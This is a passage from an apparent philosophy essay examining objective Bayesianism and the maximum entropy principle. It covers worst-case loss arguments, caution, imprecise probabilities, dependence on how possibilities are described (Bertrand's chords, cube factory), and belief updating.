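Real losses are often not additive. If a hospital has two generators, losing both is much more than twice as bad as losing one, even if they fail independently. Williamson can reply that we should presume additivity only until we know better. But if we know nothing about our losses, it is unclear why we may presume that they are additive, or that they become infinite when we are certain and wrong. A subjectivist who rejects default beliefs has little reason to accept default losses. The presumption also makes the conclusion provisional. Landes and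 Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, accept that someone who knows her true losses should arguably minimise the worst case for those. Two people with the same evidence about Jaynes's die but different losses could then rationally have different beliefs about it.

It is also hard to see why the agent should care only about the worst case. An agent with a degree of belief of 0.25 in snow does better than one with 0.3 whenever the chance is below about 0.275, which covers three quarters of the interval. The advantage of 0.3 in the worst case is 0.006, while the advantage of 0.25 in its best case is 0.019. No opponent picks the chance after seeing what we believe. Objective Bayesians can reply that the agent would need an opinion about which chances are more likely in order to weigh the cases against each other, and she has no evidence for one. That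 explains why she can't calculate an average over the cases, but it doesn't follow that she should ignore all but one of them. Grünwald and Dawid, who remain neutral about the philosophy, warn that all worst-case methods have problems.

The argument also fits awkwardly with the Dutch book argument that degrees of belief should be probabilities, which is about avoiding certain loss and measures loss in winnings and stakes, not logarithms. Wilde and Williamson call this combination unsatisfactory, and Landes and Williamson try to derive all three norms from logarithmic loss alone. They start with belief functions that need not obey the probability axioms. An agent might then be 1/6 sure of each face of a die but 0.9 sure of an odd number, so they count her losses on every proposition and not just on the individual faces. They consider all the ways of dividing the outcomes into exclusive and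 exhaustive propositions, and give each division a weight. As long as every proposition appears in some division with positive weight, the belief function with the smallest worst-case loss is a probability function that fits the evidence and maximises a generalised form of entropy.

This unification is impressive, but it depends on a restriction that already imposes part of the probability axioms. Without the restriction, an agent who fully believed every proposition, including the contradictory ones, would never suffer a logarithmic loss. Landes and Williamson exclude such an agent by rescaling all belief functions so that degrees of belief in exclusive and exhaustive propositions never sum to more than 1, which they regard as a convention about units.

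The other drawback is that different weights lead to different beliefs. In one of Landes and Williamson's examples, the only constraint is that the probability of "A and B" plus twice the probability of "A and not B" equals 0.1. Ordinary entropy gives "A and B" a probability of 0.075, and two of the generalised entropies give it 0.086 and 0.095. Landes and Williamson prefer ordinary entropy because adding an unrelated variable to the problem does not change the probabilities it gives, and they conjecture that no other suitable measure has this property. But ordinary entropy gives weight only to individual outcomes, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, and they can justify it only as the limit of measures to which the theorem does apply.

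### Caution in action

Williamson thinks the most decisive argument is a more informal appeal to caution. In his example, a patient's symptoms rule out everything except meningitis and flu, and the doctor has no evidence about which is more common. Giving meningitis a probability of 0 fits the evidence as well as giving it 1/2, but a doctor who gives it 0 will ignore a disease that could kill the patient.

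The argument is that extreme beliefs trigger risky actions. Suppose a railway controller will let a train run at full speed after a storm only if he is at least 0.95 sure that the line is clear. If his evidence allows any degree of belief from 0.5 to 0.99, he may adopt 0.99 and send the train, whereas if he adopts 0.5 he will have the line inspected first.

In a paper he drafted in 2006, Williamson tried to show that this advantage holds on average. He compared the maximum entropy principle with a minimum entropy rule, which selects the most committed belief that fits the evidence. In the snow example, the minimum entropy rule gives 0.2. If actions require a degree of belief above a threshold that lies between 1 − ε and 1, the average share of decisions in which each rule triggers the action is

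(1 + 2ε²/3)/4 for maximum entropy, and (1 + ε)/4 for minimum entropy.

With ε = 0.1 the shares are 25.2% and 27.5%, so maximising entropy is the more cautious policy. The formulas establish this, although the draft's closing sentence names the wrong rule. The difference is small and shrinks as the thresholds approach 1. With ε = 0.01 the shares are 25.0% and 25.3%.

If the thresholds can lie anywhere, the two rules tie. With a single proposition and a threshold above a half, an agent who maximises entropy acts only if every degree of belief that fits the evidence is high enough, because otherwise she would have chosen one nearer to a half. This is as cautious as a rule that respects the evidence can be. When the threshold is below a half, she acts if any permitted degree of belief is high enough, which is the least cautious such a rule can be. For example, a surgeon might be willing to operate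 if she is at least 0.4 sure that a tumour is malignant. If her evidence allows anything from 0.1 to 0.5, equivocation requires a degree of belief of 0.5, so she operates. The argument therefore depends on the premise that risky actions mostly require high degrees of belief. That is plausible for sending trains down a line that may be blocked, but less so for surgery, evacuations or arrests, which we often think justified on a fairly small probability.

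Even with high thresholds, the argument can fail when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a warning light tells the railway controller that exactly one of a hundred components is faulty, and he has no evidence about which. Maximising entropy makes him 0.99 sure that the brakes are fine, so he sends the train if his threshold for doing so is 0.95. Every probability function has to give some of the hundred possibilities very small probabilities, so nobody can be cautious about all of them. A cautious controller would be most careful about the brakes, because brake failure is the worst possibility, but maximising entropy takes no account of how bad each possibility is.

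Many Bayesians would say that caution should not influence belief at all. People deciding what to do multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, so a terrible outcome counts for a lot even if its probability is low. A doctor who is only 0.05 sure of meningitis can still treat it at once. This objection fails against Williamson's original example, because a disease with probability 0 adds nothing to the calculation however bad it is. But then caution rules out only degrees of belief at or very near 0 and 1, and gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4. Williamson's current version of the equivocation norm is little stronger than this, since it requires agents to avoid degrees of belief near 0 or 1 unless the other norms force them to adopt them.

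If caution influences belief, people with different things at stake may need different beliefs. Restricting what people may value could restore agreement. In *A Bayesian Account of Establishing*, Williamson argues for objective constraints on utilities as well as probabilities, though his purpose there is to explain when we may treat a proposition as evidence. Subjectivists who reject constraints on belief are unlikely to welcome constraints on values.

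They may add that caution is an optional stance. In his paper on voluntarism, Williamson replies that the objective Bayesian norms are part of the notion of a degree of belief. This is credible for the probability axioms if degrees of belief are betting quotients, but much less credible for equivocation. A person who consistently pays up to 25p for a bet that returns £1 if it snows clearly has a degree of belief in snow, even if she ought to have a different one.

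### Ranges instead of single numbers

Caution may also be a reason for the agent not to have a single degree of belief. If she knows only that the chance of snow is between 0.2 and 0.3, she could adopt the whole range as her state of belief. This is the theory of imprecise probability. Henry Kyburg derived such ranges from what is known about frequencies. Peter Walley interpreted them through bets, so that the bottom of the range is the most the agent will pay for a bet that returns £1 if it snows, and the top is the least she will accept for selling one.

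If our agent's degree of belief that it will snow is 0.3, she expects to gain 5p from a bet that costs 25p and returns £1 if it snows, so she should buy it. But for all she knows the chance is 0.2, in which case she can expect to lose 5p. Walley's agent will not buy this bet for more than 20p or sell it for less than 30p, so she declines to trade. Walley's agent is surely the more cautious, since even the least committed single degree of belief commits an agent to one side or the other of almost every bet.

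James Joyce adds that a single number does not show how much evidence a belief rests on. An agent who knows that a coin is fair should believe in heads to degree 0.5. According to the maximum entropy principle, so should an agent who knows nothing about the coin. If beliefs can be ranges, the first agent's degree of belief is still 0.5, but the second's is the whole range from 0 to 1. Objective Bayesians can reply that this difference is already present in the agents' evidence and need not also appear in their beliefs. This seems reasonable, as long as the agent consults her evidence before betting against a better-informed opponent.

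The main objection to ranges is that they make it harder to decide. A council must either grit the roads tonight or leave them. If gritting costs less than the expected damage when the chance of snow is 0.3, but more when it is 0.2, a range that includes both values doesn't determine which it should do. Landes and Williamson point out that some defenders of imprecise probability first adopt a range and then select one function from it for making decisions. Keynes similarly thought that there is no basis for calculating the probabilities of wars or copper prices, but that the need to act "compels us as practical men" to behave as if there were. If the agent also selects the function by minimising the worst case, her decisions will be exactly those of an objective Bayesian, and the two views will differ only in whether the selected function counts as a belief.

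Defenders of ranges can skip the second step and compare actions directly, for instance by choosing the one with the highest worst-case expected value. The council would then grit the roads, and the agent would still turn down the 25p bet. An objective Bayesian whose degree of belief is 0.3 would also grit the roads, but she would buy the bet, so this policy differs from hers.

In 2010 Adam Elga raised a problem for Walley's approach. Suppose the agent is offered a bet for 22p that returns £1 if it snows, and then one for 74p that returns £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs 96p and returns £1 whatever happens. Walley's agent will pay at most 20p for the first bet and 70p for the second, so if she considers each on its own, she turns both down and misses a certain gain of 4p. The agent with a degree of belief of 0.3 in snow at least buys the first bet, from which she expects to gain 8p. If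 Walley's agent knows that both offers are coming, she can plan to accept both. If she doesn't know, it is hard to blame her for missing a gain she could not foresee.

Statisticians often use ranges more modestly, in sensitivity analysis, where they repeat a calculation with many priors and report how much the answer changes. For the two researchers who ended up 0.09 and 0.91 sure that a drug works, the honest conclusion would be that the trial has not settled the matter. If the trial had favoured the drug by a factor of a thousand instead of ten, they would have ended up at 0.91 and more than 0.99, and the choice of prior would hardly have mattered. A subjectivist can get a good deal of objectivity this way without an equivocation norm.

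But someone has to choose which priors to include. If the range includes every prior strictly between 0 and 1, the posteriors also cover everything strictly between 0 and 1, however strong the evidence is. An agent who starts with this full range and updates each prior by conditionalisation never learns anything about the drug. To avoid this, she has to leave out the most extreme priors, and she needs a reason for doing so that does not come from the evidence. Defenders of ranges therefore need a norm that goes beyond the evidence, much as objective Bayesians do, but it can be weaker because it only has to exclude the extremes, not select a single function.

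### How much risk of error to accept

Landes and Williamson suggest that one could also read the argument from worst-case loss without reference to action. Logarithmic loss would then measure how inaccurate a belief is, and an agent would choose the belief whose expected inaccuracy is smallest in the worst case. This reading removes the worry about unknown practical losses, because there may be one correct measure of inaccuracy whatever people use their beliefs for. But it makes the focus on the worst case more conspicuous. Some people might prefer to risk a larger error for the chance of being closer to the truth.

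Richard Pettigrew argues that this preference can be rational. We choose a prior before we have any probabilities for calculating expected accuracy, so we need a rule for choosing under complete uncertainty. Abraham Wald's rule compares options only by their worst cases. Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best case as well, and Pettigrew develops a more general version of this idea. He holds that people may rationally differ in how they weight the cases, just as they may rationally differ in how willing they are to risk their money.

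The snow example shows how much depends on the weights. Let w be the weight an agent gives to the best case, with 1 − w for the worst. For any degree of belief below a half, the best case is that the chance is 0.2 and the worst is that it is 0.3. Her weighted expected loss is therefore the same as if the chance were 0.2w + 0.3(1 − w), and the degree of belief that minimises it is

x = 0.3 − 0.1w.

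A complete pessimist, with w = 0, adopts 0.3 and agrees with the objective Bayesian. Someone who gives the two cases equal weight adopts 0.25. A complete optimist adopts 0.2, as the minimum entropy rule recommends. All three use the same evidence and the same measure of loss, so the subjectivist's 0.25 may reflect a moderate attitude to the risk of error rather than an arbitrary choice.

With no evidence at all, the differences are larger. If we measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance from the truth, anyone who gives the best case a weight of 0.5 or less should believe in snow to degree 0.5. Someone who gives it a weight of 0.7 should adopt either 0.7 or 0.3, and the rule favours neither. Objective Bayesians may find it odd that rationality requires the agent to take a side without determining which, but Pettigrew thinks reason allows a willingness to take such a gamble.

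People may also differ in which errors they mind most. In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Babic measures the riskiness of a set of beliefs by how sensitive the agent is to different kinds of error, and shows that this risk mirrors a generalised form of entropy. For an agent who minds both kinds of error equally, the safest degree of belief in a yes-or-no matter is a half. If she thinks it worse to be too confident that a patient is healthy than to be too confident that he is ill, the safest degree of belief will in general lie elsewhere. So even an agent who wants to minimise risk needs a reason to treat the two errors alike to arrive at the Principle of Indifference.

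An objective Bayesian's best reply may be that beliefs often affect other people. Patients and passengers did not agree to share the optimism of a doctor or a railway controller, and readers of a scientific paper want conclusions that don't depend on the researchers' taste for risk. This gives experts a good reason to adopt a common and fairly cautious policy when others depend on them, but it does not apply to private beliefs that affect no one else, such as a person's guess about whether it will snow.

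## Dependence on how the possibilities are described

An agent who wants to be as uncommitted as possible divides her belief evenly among the possibilities, so her degrees of belief can depend on how she lists them. Williamson discusses a book that an agent knows nothing about. If "colourful" is her only word for its appearance, there are two possibilities, and under the maximum entropy principle, her degree of belief that the book is not colourful is 1/2. If she instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and a book is colourful when at least one of them applies, there are eight possibilities, because a book can have several of these colours. The book has none of the colours in only one of the eight, so her degree of belief that it is not colourful is 1/8.

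When two vocabularies give different probabilities, it isn't always clear which one is too crude. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider an agent who knows only that half of all birds fly and wonders whether some animal is a bird. With the words "bird" and "flies" there are four possibilities, and the principle gives a probability of 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird" there are only three, because every flying bird is a bird, and the probability rises to 2/3, even though either vocabulary can express everything the agent knows.

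### Adding a definition

Williamson's 2005 survey credits Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská (1997) with a repair for the book example. An agent who learns the three colour words should keep the word "colourful" and add to her evidence that a book is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green. Williamson writes that this restores the probability of 1/2, but it gives a probability of 1/8 that the book is not colourful, the same as the three colour words give alone. The four words have sixteen combinations, and the definition rules out the eight that misapply "colourful". The remaining eight are the old combinations of red, blue and green, each with the correct label attached. The evidence favours none of them, so each gets 1/8, and only one of them describes a book that is not colourful.

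In a later paper, *What You See Is What You Get* (2014), Paris answers Teddy Seidenfeld, who described the throw of a die by 14 "views" instead of six faces. A view consists of the top score and whether it is below, equal to or above the total on the visible side faces. Only one view has a 1 on top, so spreading probability evenly over the views lowers the probability of a 1 from 1/6 to 1/14. Paris replies that an agent who thinks this way of dividing the outcomes is relevant also needs to include the parallel divisions, one for each way of renumbering the faces. The probability of a 1 then returns to 1/6.

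The same treatment works for the book if the agent divides "colourful" into red, blue and green, and "not colourful" into black, white and grey. A book can have one or more of the bright colours and none of the dull ones in seven ways, and the reverse in another seven, so "not colourful" gets 7/14, or 1/2. In general, according to Halpern and Koller, maximum entropy leads to the same beliefs in both vocabularies if each possibility in the old one splits into the same number of possibilities in the new one.

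This helps an agent who already has a list and wants to add detail without disturbing her beliefs, but it doesn't help her choose the list. Someone who grew up with "red", "blue" and "green" and learned "colourful" later would start with a degree of belief of 1/8 and have no reason to change it. Paris accepts this, and argues that a person who thought the 14 views summed up everything relevant should give a 1 probability 1/14, and that it would be wrong to blame the principle for that. This fairly defends maximum entropy as a way to draw conclusions from a given list. Objective Bayesians need more, because they hold that evidence fixes belief, and it can do so only if it also fixes the list.

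### Why another rule would not help

No rule that always selects a single probability function can avoid the problem. Suppose a book is exactly one of red, blue, green or colourless. Suppose also that some rule, applied without evidence, gives "colourful" the probability α however we describe the possibilities. The rule uses only the structure of the list of possibilities, so it must treat "red" and "not red" just as it treats "colourful" and "not colourful". Red therefore has probability α, and by the same reasoning so do blue and green. But "colourful" means "red, blue or green", so its probability must be both α and 3α, which is possible only if α is 0. The same argument shows that "not colourful" has probability 0, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

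Halpern and Koller extend this to rules that may leave the agent with a range of probabilities. They call a rule robust if an agent's conclusions about a subject stay the same when she links it to a new vocabulary, provided the link implies nothing new about the subject. The definition of "colourful" is such a link. They prove that, under mild conditions on the kinds of evidence a rule can handle, every robust rule is "essentially entailment", which means that the agent in effect has to keep every belief that fits the evidence. For example, if the evidence puts the chance of snow between 0.2 and 0.3, a robust rule can at most exclude the two end points.

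Representation independence is a weaker requirement. It demands only that a rule reach the same conclusions under every translation that preserves logical relations. In 2005 Williamson cited an earlier version of Halpern and Koller's paper for the claim that any rule that meets this requirement and ignores irrelevant information must keep every belief that fits the evidence. Halpern and Koller withdrew a claim of this kind in the full paper, because Manfred Jaeger had shown it to be false. For example, a rule could strengthen "at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3" and otherwise add nothing to the evidence. This rule is arbitrary, but it gives corresponding answers in every vocabulary.

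The surviving result is still damaging. If the evidence consists of plain facts, with no probabilities, a representation-independent rule implies only that an undecided proposition has a probability somewhere between 0 and 1. Unlike maximum entropy, such a rule also cannot treat unconnected matters as independent by default.

These theorems are not a problem for an empirically based subjectivist. She doesn't calculate her opinion from her vocabulary, so she can give "colourful" and "red, blue or green" the same probability because they mean the same thing. But anyone who wants a rule that selects one belief has to let that belief depend on how the possibilities are described, and needs to explain why it should.

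### Whether a language is evidence

Williamson explains this dependence by arguing that a language already contains knowledge about the world. For example, a community with dozens of words for snow probably lives among a lot of it. He thinks a vocabulary can also reflect which kinds are natural, which variables are relevant to one another, and perhaps which possibilities deserve equal treatment. On this view, belief should depend on language because it should depend on evidence, and Williamson criticizes empirically based subjectivism for not making belief depend on language.

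He supports this with an example that Colin Howson had used against the Principle of Indifference. An agent knows only that there are exactly two individuals, and wonders whether at least one has a property Q. If her language has no names for the individuals, she can distinguish three cases, in which none, one or both have Q. At least one has Q in two of the three cases, so the probability is 2/3. If her language also has the names "a" and "b", they may refer to the same individual or to different ones. Each option allows four patterns of Q, which makes eight cases. At least one individual has Q in six of them, so the probability becomes 3/4.

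Williamson notes that the language without names suits bosons, particles that are indistinguishable even in principle, while the language with names suits the distinguishable particles of classical physics. Choosing between the languages would then express a belief about which kind of particle is involved.

The example shows that distinguishability matters, but physicists learned about it from experiments, and an agent can state their findings in either language. If she knows that the particles are bosons, she should be 2/3 sure that something has Q, even if her language has names for them. A lack of names also doesn't determine the probability. Electrons are indistinguishable too, but two of them never share a state. If having Q and lacking Q are the only two states available, exactly one electron has Q, and the probability that something has Q is 1.

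People can also easily learn new words without gaining evidence. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. Suppose an English speaker who is 1/2 sure that an unseen book is partly blue learns these words, then applies the maximum entropy principle to the four combinations of each shade being present or absent. Her degree of belief that the book is partly blue rises to 3/4, although she has learned nothing about the book. Halpern and Koller, who have some sympathy with the idea that a choice of language carries information, raise a similar objection. Two agents with different sensors have different vocabularies, but both can talk about the distance to a tree. It seems unreasonable that they should disagree about the distance before either has observed anything, and that they should swap opinions if they swapped sensors.

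Williamson admits that nobody has worked out how to turn the knowledge in a language into explicit constraints. Until someone does, one can defend almost any even distribution by saying the language must have contained the relevant knowledge. The reply also weakens the uniqueness thesis, which would no longer require people with different vocabularies to agree about the book.

Halpern and Koller prefer a compromise in which conclusions stay the same under reasonable changes of description. For example, it is reasonable to replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". They show how to choose starting probabilities that keep conclusions the same under any given class of changes. This seems the most sensible approach for someone designing a reasoning program, but the designer has to decide which changes are reasonable, and the method may leave many starting probabilities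 instead of one.

### Chords and cubes

The problem is harder for quantities that vary continuously, because there is no finite list of possibilities to count. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre.

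| What the agent treats evenly | Condition for a long chord | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The position of one end on the circumference, with the other end fixed at a corner of the triangle | The end lies on the third of the circumference between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| The distance of the chord from the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| The position of the chord's midpoint in the circle | The midpoint lies in an inner circle of half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

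Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example has the same structure but simpler geometry. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. If we spread probability evenly over lengths from 0 to 2 cm, the answer is 1/2. But a 1 cm edge gives a face of 1 cm², and faces can be up to 4 cm², so spreading probability evenly over areas gives 1/4. Volumes can be up to 8 cm³, and spreading it evenly over them gives 1/8.

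It is difficult to say that language carries evidence here. A cube's edge length determines its volume, and vice versa, so the two descriptions distinguish exactly the same possibilities. Maximising entropy does not help either, because the obvious counterpart of entropy for a continuous quantity, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, is highest for an even spread over x, whether x is the edge length or the volume.

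### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

Jaynes had a remedy for this defect in 1968. He measured how far a density p is from a reference function m by the continuous version of cross-entropy,

d(p, m) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx,

and chose the p that fits the evidence and is closest to m. If we switch from length to volume, p and m change by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the choice no longer depends on the quantity. It depends instead on m, which Jaynes wanted to derive from the symmetries of the problem. His principle was that if a description doesn't distinguish between two problems, they should have the same solution.

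Jaynes's "The Well-Posed Problem" (1973) treats Bertrand's chords as long straws thrown from far away at a circle on the floor. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size, its exact position or the direction from which we view it, so Jaynes required an answer that stays the same if we change any of them slightly.

1. Turning the circle makes no difference to any of the three answers.
2. Changing the size rules out 1/3. Draw a second circle with the same centre and half the radius, and consider only the straws that cross both. If the ends of the chords are evenly spread on the large circle, about 48% of these straws make long chords in the small circle, where the rule itself requires a third.
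3. Moving the circle rules out 1/4. If the midpoints are evenly spread in one circle, the same straws have unevenly spread midpoints in a circle slightly to the side.

Only a uniform distribution of distances from the centre passes all three tests, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a circle, and the results of 128 tosses closely fitted this solution.

Jaynes's solution works for the problem about straws, but it is less clear that it solves Bertrand's problem, which does not mention straws. The third test, which moves the circle, makes sense only if the same line could have crossed a circle somewhere else. If someone instead draws a chord by marking two points on the circumference, the line does not exist before the circle does, and moving the circle moves the points with it. Nicholas Shackel objected in 2007 that Jaynes had replaced a general question with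 a narrower one. Alon Drory went further in 2015, arguing that the same symmetries yield each of Bertrand's answers when applied to different ways of selecting chords. If so, the symmetries settle the probability only after we know how someone selects the chord, and that knowledge is ordinary evidence.

Others have tried to save the principle. Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) proposed averaging over all possible ways of selecting a chord, but such an average needs its own weights. At about the same time, Zalán Gyenis and Miklós Rédei argued that the paradox shows only that an even distribution can become uneven when we relabel the outcomes. They consider this harmless, but they also deny that indifference can guarantee successful predictions. Paris says that the debate continues, and he defends indifference only for finite lists, between possibilities that can be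 interchanged without changing the evidence.

For the cubes, the natural symmetry is a change in the unit of length, which leads to a reference function proportional to 1/x. This function gives equal weight to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 1 to 2 cm and 2 to 4 cm. If edges lie between 1 and 4 cm, the probability of an edge of at most 2 cm is then 1/2, whether we calculate it from lengths, areas or volumes. But van Fraassen's factory has no minimum size, and the total weight of 1/x between 0 and any positive length is infinite, so no probability distribution has this form. If we add a minimum edge of 0.01 cm, the probability of an edge above 1 cm is about 0.13, and with a minimum of 0.0001 cm it is 0.07, so the answer depends on a limit about which the agent has no evidence. Known limits also weaken the case for the symmetry itself, since an agent who knows that edges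 stop at 2 cm knows something about the scale.

### Infinitely many possibilities

Nobody can spread belief evenly over all the positive whole numbers that someone might have in mind if probability is countably additive, as most mathematicians assume. Countable additivity means that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Here the total must be 1, but if every number had the same probability, the total would be 0 if that probability were 0 and infinite if it were any higher.

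De Finetti was willing to give up countable additivity and let every number have probability 0. Williamson thinks that the betting argument forbids this. An agent who gives each number probability 0 considers it fair to promise, for nothing in return, to pay £1 if that number is the right one. If she makes this promise for every number, she is certain to lose £1, because exactly one number is right. Objective Bayesians who rely on Dutch books to justify the probability axioms can't easily object that nobody could make infinitely many bets.

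The agent must therefore favour some numbers over others, without any evidence for doing so. Her freedom is very large.

| Probability of the number n | Probability that it is at most 10 |
|---|---|
| 1/2^n | 0.999 |
| 1/(n(n + 1)) | 0.909 |
| 0.0001 × 0.9999^(n − 1) | 0.001 |

Evidence can remove this freedom. For instance, if the agent knows that the expected value is 10, entropy has a maximum at the distribution 0.1 × 0.9^(n − 1).

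For cases without such evidence, Williamson replies that objectivity comes in degrees, and that a theory can hardly be faulted for not supplying a reason where there is none. He argues that all Bayesians allow some arbitrary choice and that objective Bayesians allow the least. This is true overall, but in this case two agents with the same evidence can have degrees of belief of 0.999 and 0.001 that the number is at most 10, which is as much disagreement as a strict subjectivist would tolerate.

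He also suggests that infinity may be only a tool for thinking about a universe that is large but finite. But then someone has to decide where the finite list ends, and an even spread over the first million numbers is very different from an even spread over the first billion. Finiteness doesn't help with the cubes either. If we round lengths to the nearest thousandth of a centimetre, or volumes to the nearest thousandth of a cubic centimetre, both lists are finite, but an even spread over the lengths still gives about 1/2 and an even spread over the volumes still gives about 1/8.

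### Even-handedness between chances

George Masterton's suggestion in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian*, that an agent should spread her belief evenly over hypotheses about the chances, amounts to choosing a different list. The agent considers densities ρ over the chance functions P that fit her evidence, chooses the one with the highest entropy, −∫ ρ(P) log ρ(P) dP, which is the even one, and adopts the chance she then expects:

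belief in A = ∫ ρ(P) P(A) dP.

Landes and Masterton develop the proposal in *Invariant Equivocation* and show that it always selects the centre of mass of the chance functions that fit the evidence. If a coin's chance of heads lies either between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.8, then under this proposal the agent should believe in heads to degree 0.47. Williamson's answer is 0.5, because the convex hull of the possible chances includes 0.5.

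Their main example is a coin from one of three machines. Machine A makes coins with a chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, machine B between 0.54 and 0.72, and machine C between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's agent believes in heads to degree 0.5, as if B and C did not exist. Masterton's agent believes in it to degree 0.67 or so (the draft's figure of 0.658 comes from a slip in measuring the intervals). Now suppose there are fifty machines of type C and one each of the others. Neither answer changes, which Landes and Masterton find peculiar. They recommend dividing belief evenly among the 52 machines and then taking the centre of each machine's interval, which gives

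(0.50 + 0.63 + 50 × 0.76)/52 = 0.7525.

The criticism of Williamson is fair if the agent must ignore the number of machines, but Williamson could treat the proportion of type C machines as evidence about where the coin came from. The lowest expected chance of heads is then about 0.67, and his agent would adopt that value. The recommendation also brings back the problem of the book. If we divide machine A's interval at 0.5 and count the halves as separate scenarios, A accounts for two of four scenarios instead of one of three. Landes and Masterton answer that the evidence determines the right division into scenarios. That is plausible for machines, which we can count, but they admit they have no general method for harder cases.

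The two approaches are sensitive to different additions to the agent's language. Suppose she knows only that the chance of snow is at most 0.5. Masterton's centre of mass rule then gives snow a probability of 0.25, and Williamson's rule gives it 0.5. If she adds an unrelated proposition, such as that the bus will be late, the centre of mass rises to 0.3125, and further unrelated propositions push it towards 0.5, while Williamson's answer stays the same. But if she adds hypotheses about the chance of snow and spreads her belief evenly over them, Williamson's answer changes to 0.25. Masterton's does not change, even if she goes on to consider hypotheses about the probabilities of the chance hypotheses. Landes and Masterton consider this comparison a draw. Another version of their rule is unaffected by unrelated propositions, but it often selects a belief at the very edge of what the evidence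 allows, which is the feature they like least in Williamson's rule. They find no conclusive argument for either approach, though they expect the centre of mass to suit most circumstances.

Changing the list also does not remove the difficulty about cubes, because one can describe chances in more than one way. Suppose an engineer knows that the chance of a fault is between 0.01 and 0.5. If she spreads her belief evenly over the possible chances, she is about 0.26 sure of a fault. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds instead, which treats "fault" and "no fault" just as symmetrically. If she spreads her belief evenly over that, she is 0.15 sure.

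## Changing beliefs when new evidence arrives

Suppose an engineer has a degree of belief of 0.26 that there is a fault, then learns E from an inspection report. Subjectivists usually say she should conditionalise, which means adopting her old degree of belief in a fault given E. On Williamson's view, she should add E to her evidence, work out which probability functions fit that evidence, and adopt the one with the highest entropy, without using her old beliefs in the calculation.

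Subjectivists need a rule for changing beliefs more than objective Bayesians do. Williamson points out that without one, a consultant with no evidence could be certain on Monday that a patient has cancer and certain on Tuesday that he does not, and a strict subjectivist would have to call both opinions rational. An objective Bayesian's beliefs can't shift like this, because they change only when the evidence changes.

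However, neither camp is unanimous about conditionalisation. Jaynes and Carnap both accepted it, while Howson, a subjectivist, endorses it only in a limited way. In *Deconstructing Dynamic Dutch Books*, Williamson (2012) treats it as just one possible way of updating and prefers the maximum entropy principle wherever the two give different results.

### When the two rules agree

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a die except that it has six faces, and then learns that it landed on an even number. If she conditionalises, she rules out 1, 3 and 5 and rescales the remaining probabilities, which gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. If she maximises entropy afresh, she spreads her belief evenly over the same three faces and gets the same probabilities.

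Williamson restates an older theorem on which the rules agree if four conditions hold:

1. The agent already had a degree of belief in E.
2. E is "simple", meaning that the only constraint it adds is that E has probability 1.
3. E is consistent with the earlier constraints.
4. The old beliefs, conditionalised on E, still satisfy the earlier constraints.

The proof is short when the earlier constraints fix expected values. Let p be the function of highest entropy before the agent learns E, and q any other function that satisfies the same constraints. Because of the exponential form of p, log p is a constant plus a weighted sum of the quantities whose expected values the evidence fixes, so its average is the same under q as under p. It follows that

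H(q) = H(p) − d(q, p),

and the q with the highest entropy is the one closest to p. Among functions that give E probability 1, the closest to p is p conditionalised on E. If that function satisfies the old constraints, it is the answer.

Williamson argues that whenever one of the conditions fails, maximising entropy is the better policy. An example from Teddy Seidenfeld's 1986 paper on entropy tests this claim. An agent knows that a die's expected score is 3.5, so she gives each face probability 1/6. She then learns that the die landed on an even number. Conditionalising gives 1/3 to each even face, which raises the expected score to 4. If she instead maximises entropy and keeps the expected score at 3.5, the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. Williamson replies that if the 3.5 figure still constrains her beliefs, conditionalising violates that constraint, and if it doesn't,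 she should drop it. Without the constraint, maximising entropy also gives 1/3 to each even face, so the two methods agree.

That reply works less well for Jaynes's die, whose throws average 4.5 spots. Conditionalising on an even result assigns probabilities of 0.13, 0.28 and 0.59 to 2, 4 and 6, which preserves the old evidence that high numbers are more common. An agent who drops the constraint on the average assigns 1/3 to each, as though she knew nothing about the die. If she keeps it, she gets 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, as though the even throws alone had to average 4.5. Conditionalisation seems to combine the two pieces of evidence better here, because the average describes the die and the even result describes a single throw.

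### Certainty about what one will learn

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that someone who maximises entropy has to be certain in advance about what she will learn. They discussed the energy of a physical system, but an experiment with the possible results 1, 2 and 3 also illustrates the argument. Let D_x be the evidence that the expected result is x.

1. With no evidence, the agent gives each result a probability of 1/3.
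2. If she learns D_x, she adopts the function of highest entropy with an expected value of x. The probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are then in the ratio 1 : r : r², where r depends on x.
3. The probability of 2 is therefore 1/(1 + r + 1/r). Since r + 1/r is never below 2, and equals 2 only when r is 1, this probability is at most 1/3 and reaches 1/3 only when x is 2.
4. If her belief after learning D_x equals her present belief given D_x, the law of total probability makes her present belief in 2 an average of the possible later ones, weighted by how probable she thinks each D_x is.
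5. An average of numbers that never exceed 1/3 can equal 1/3 only if all the weight is on cases where the number is exactly 1/3. So she must already give D_2 a probability of 1.

| Expected value learned | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

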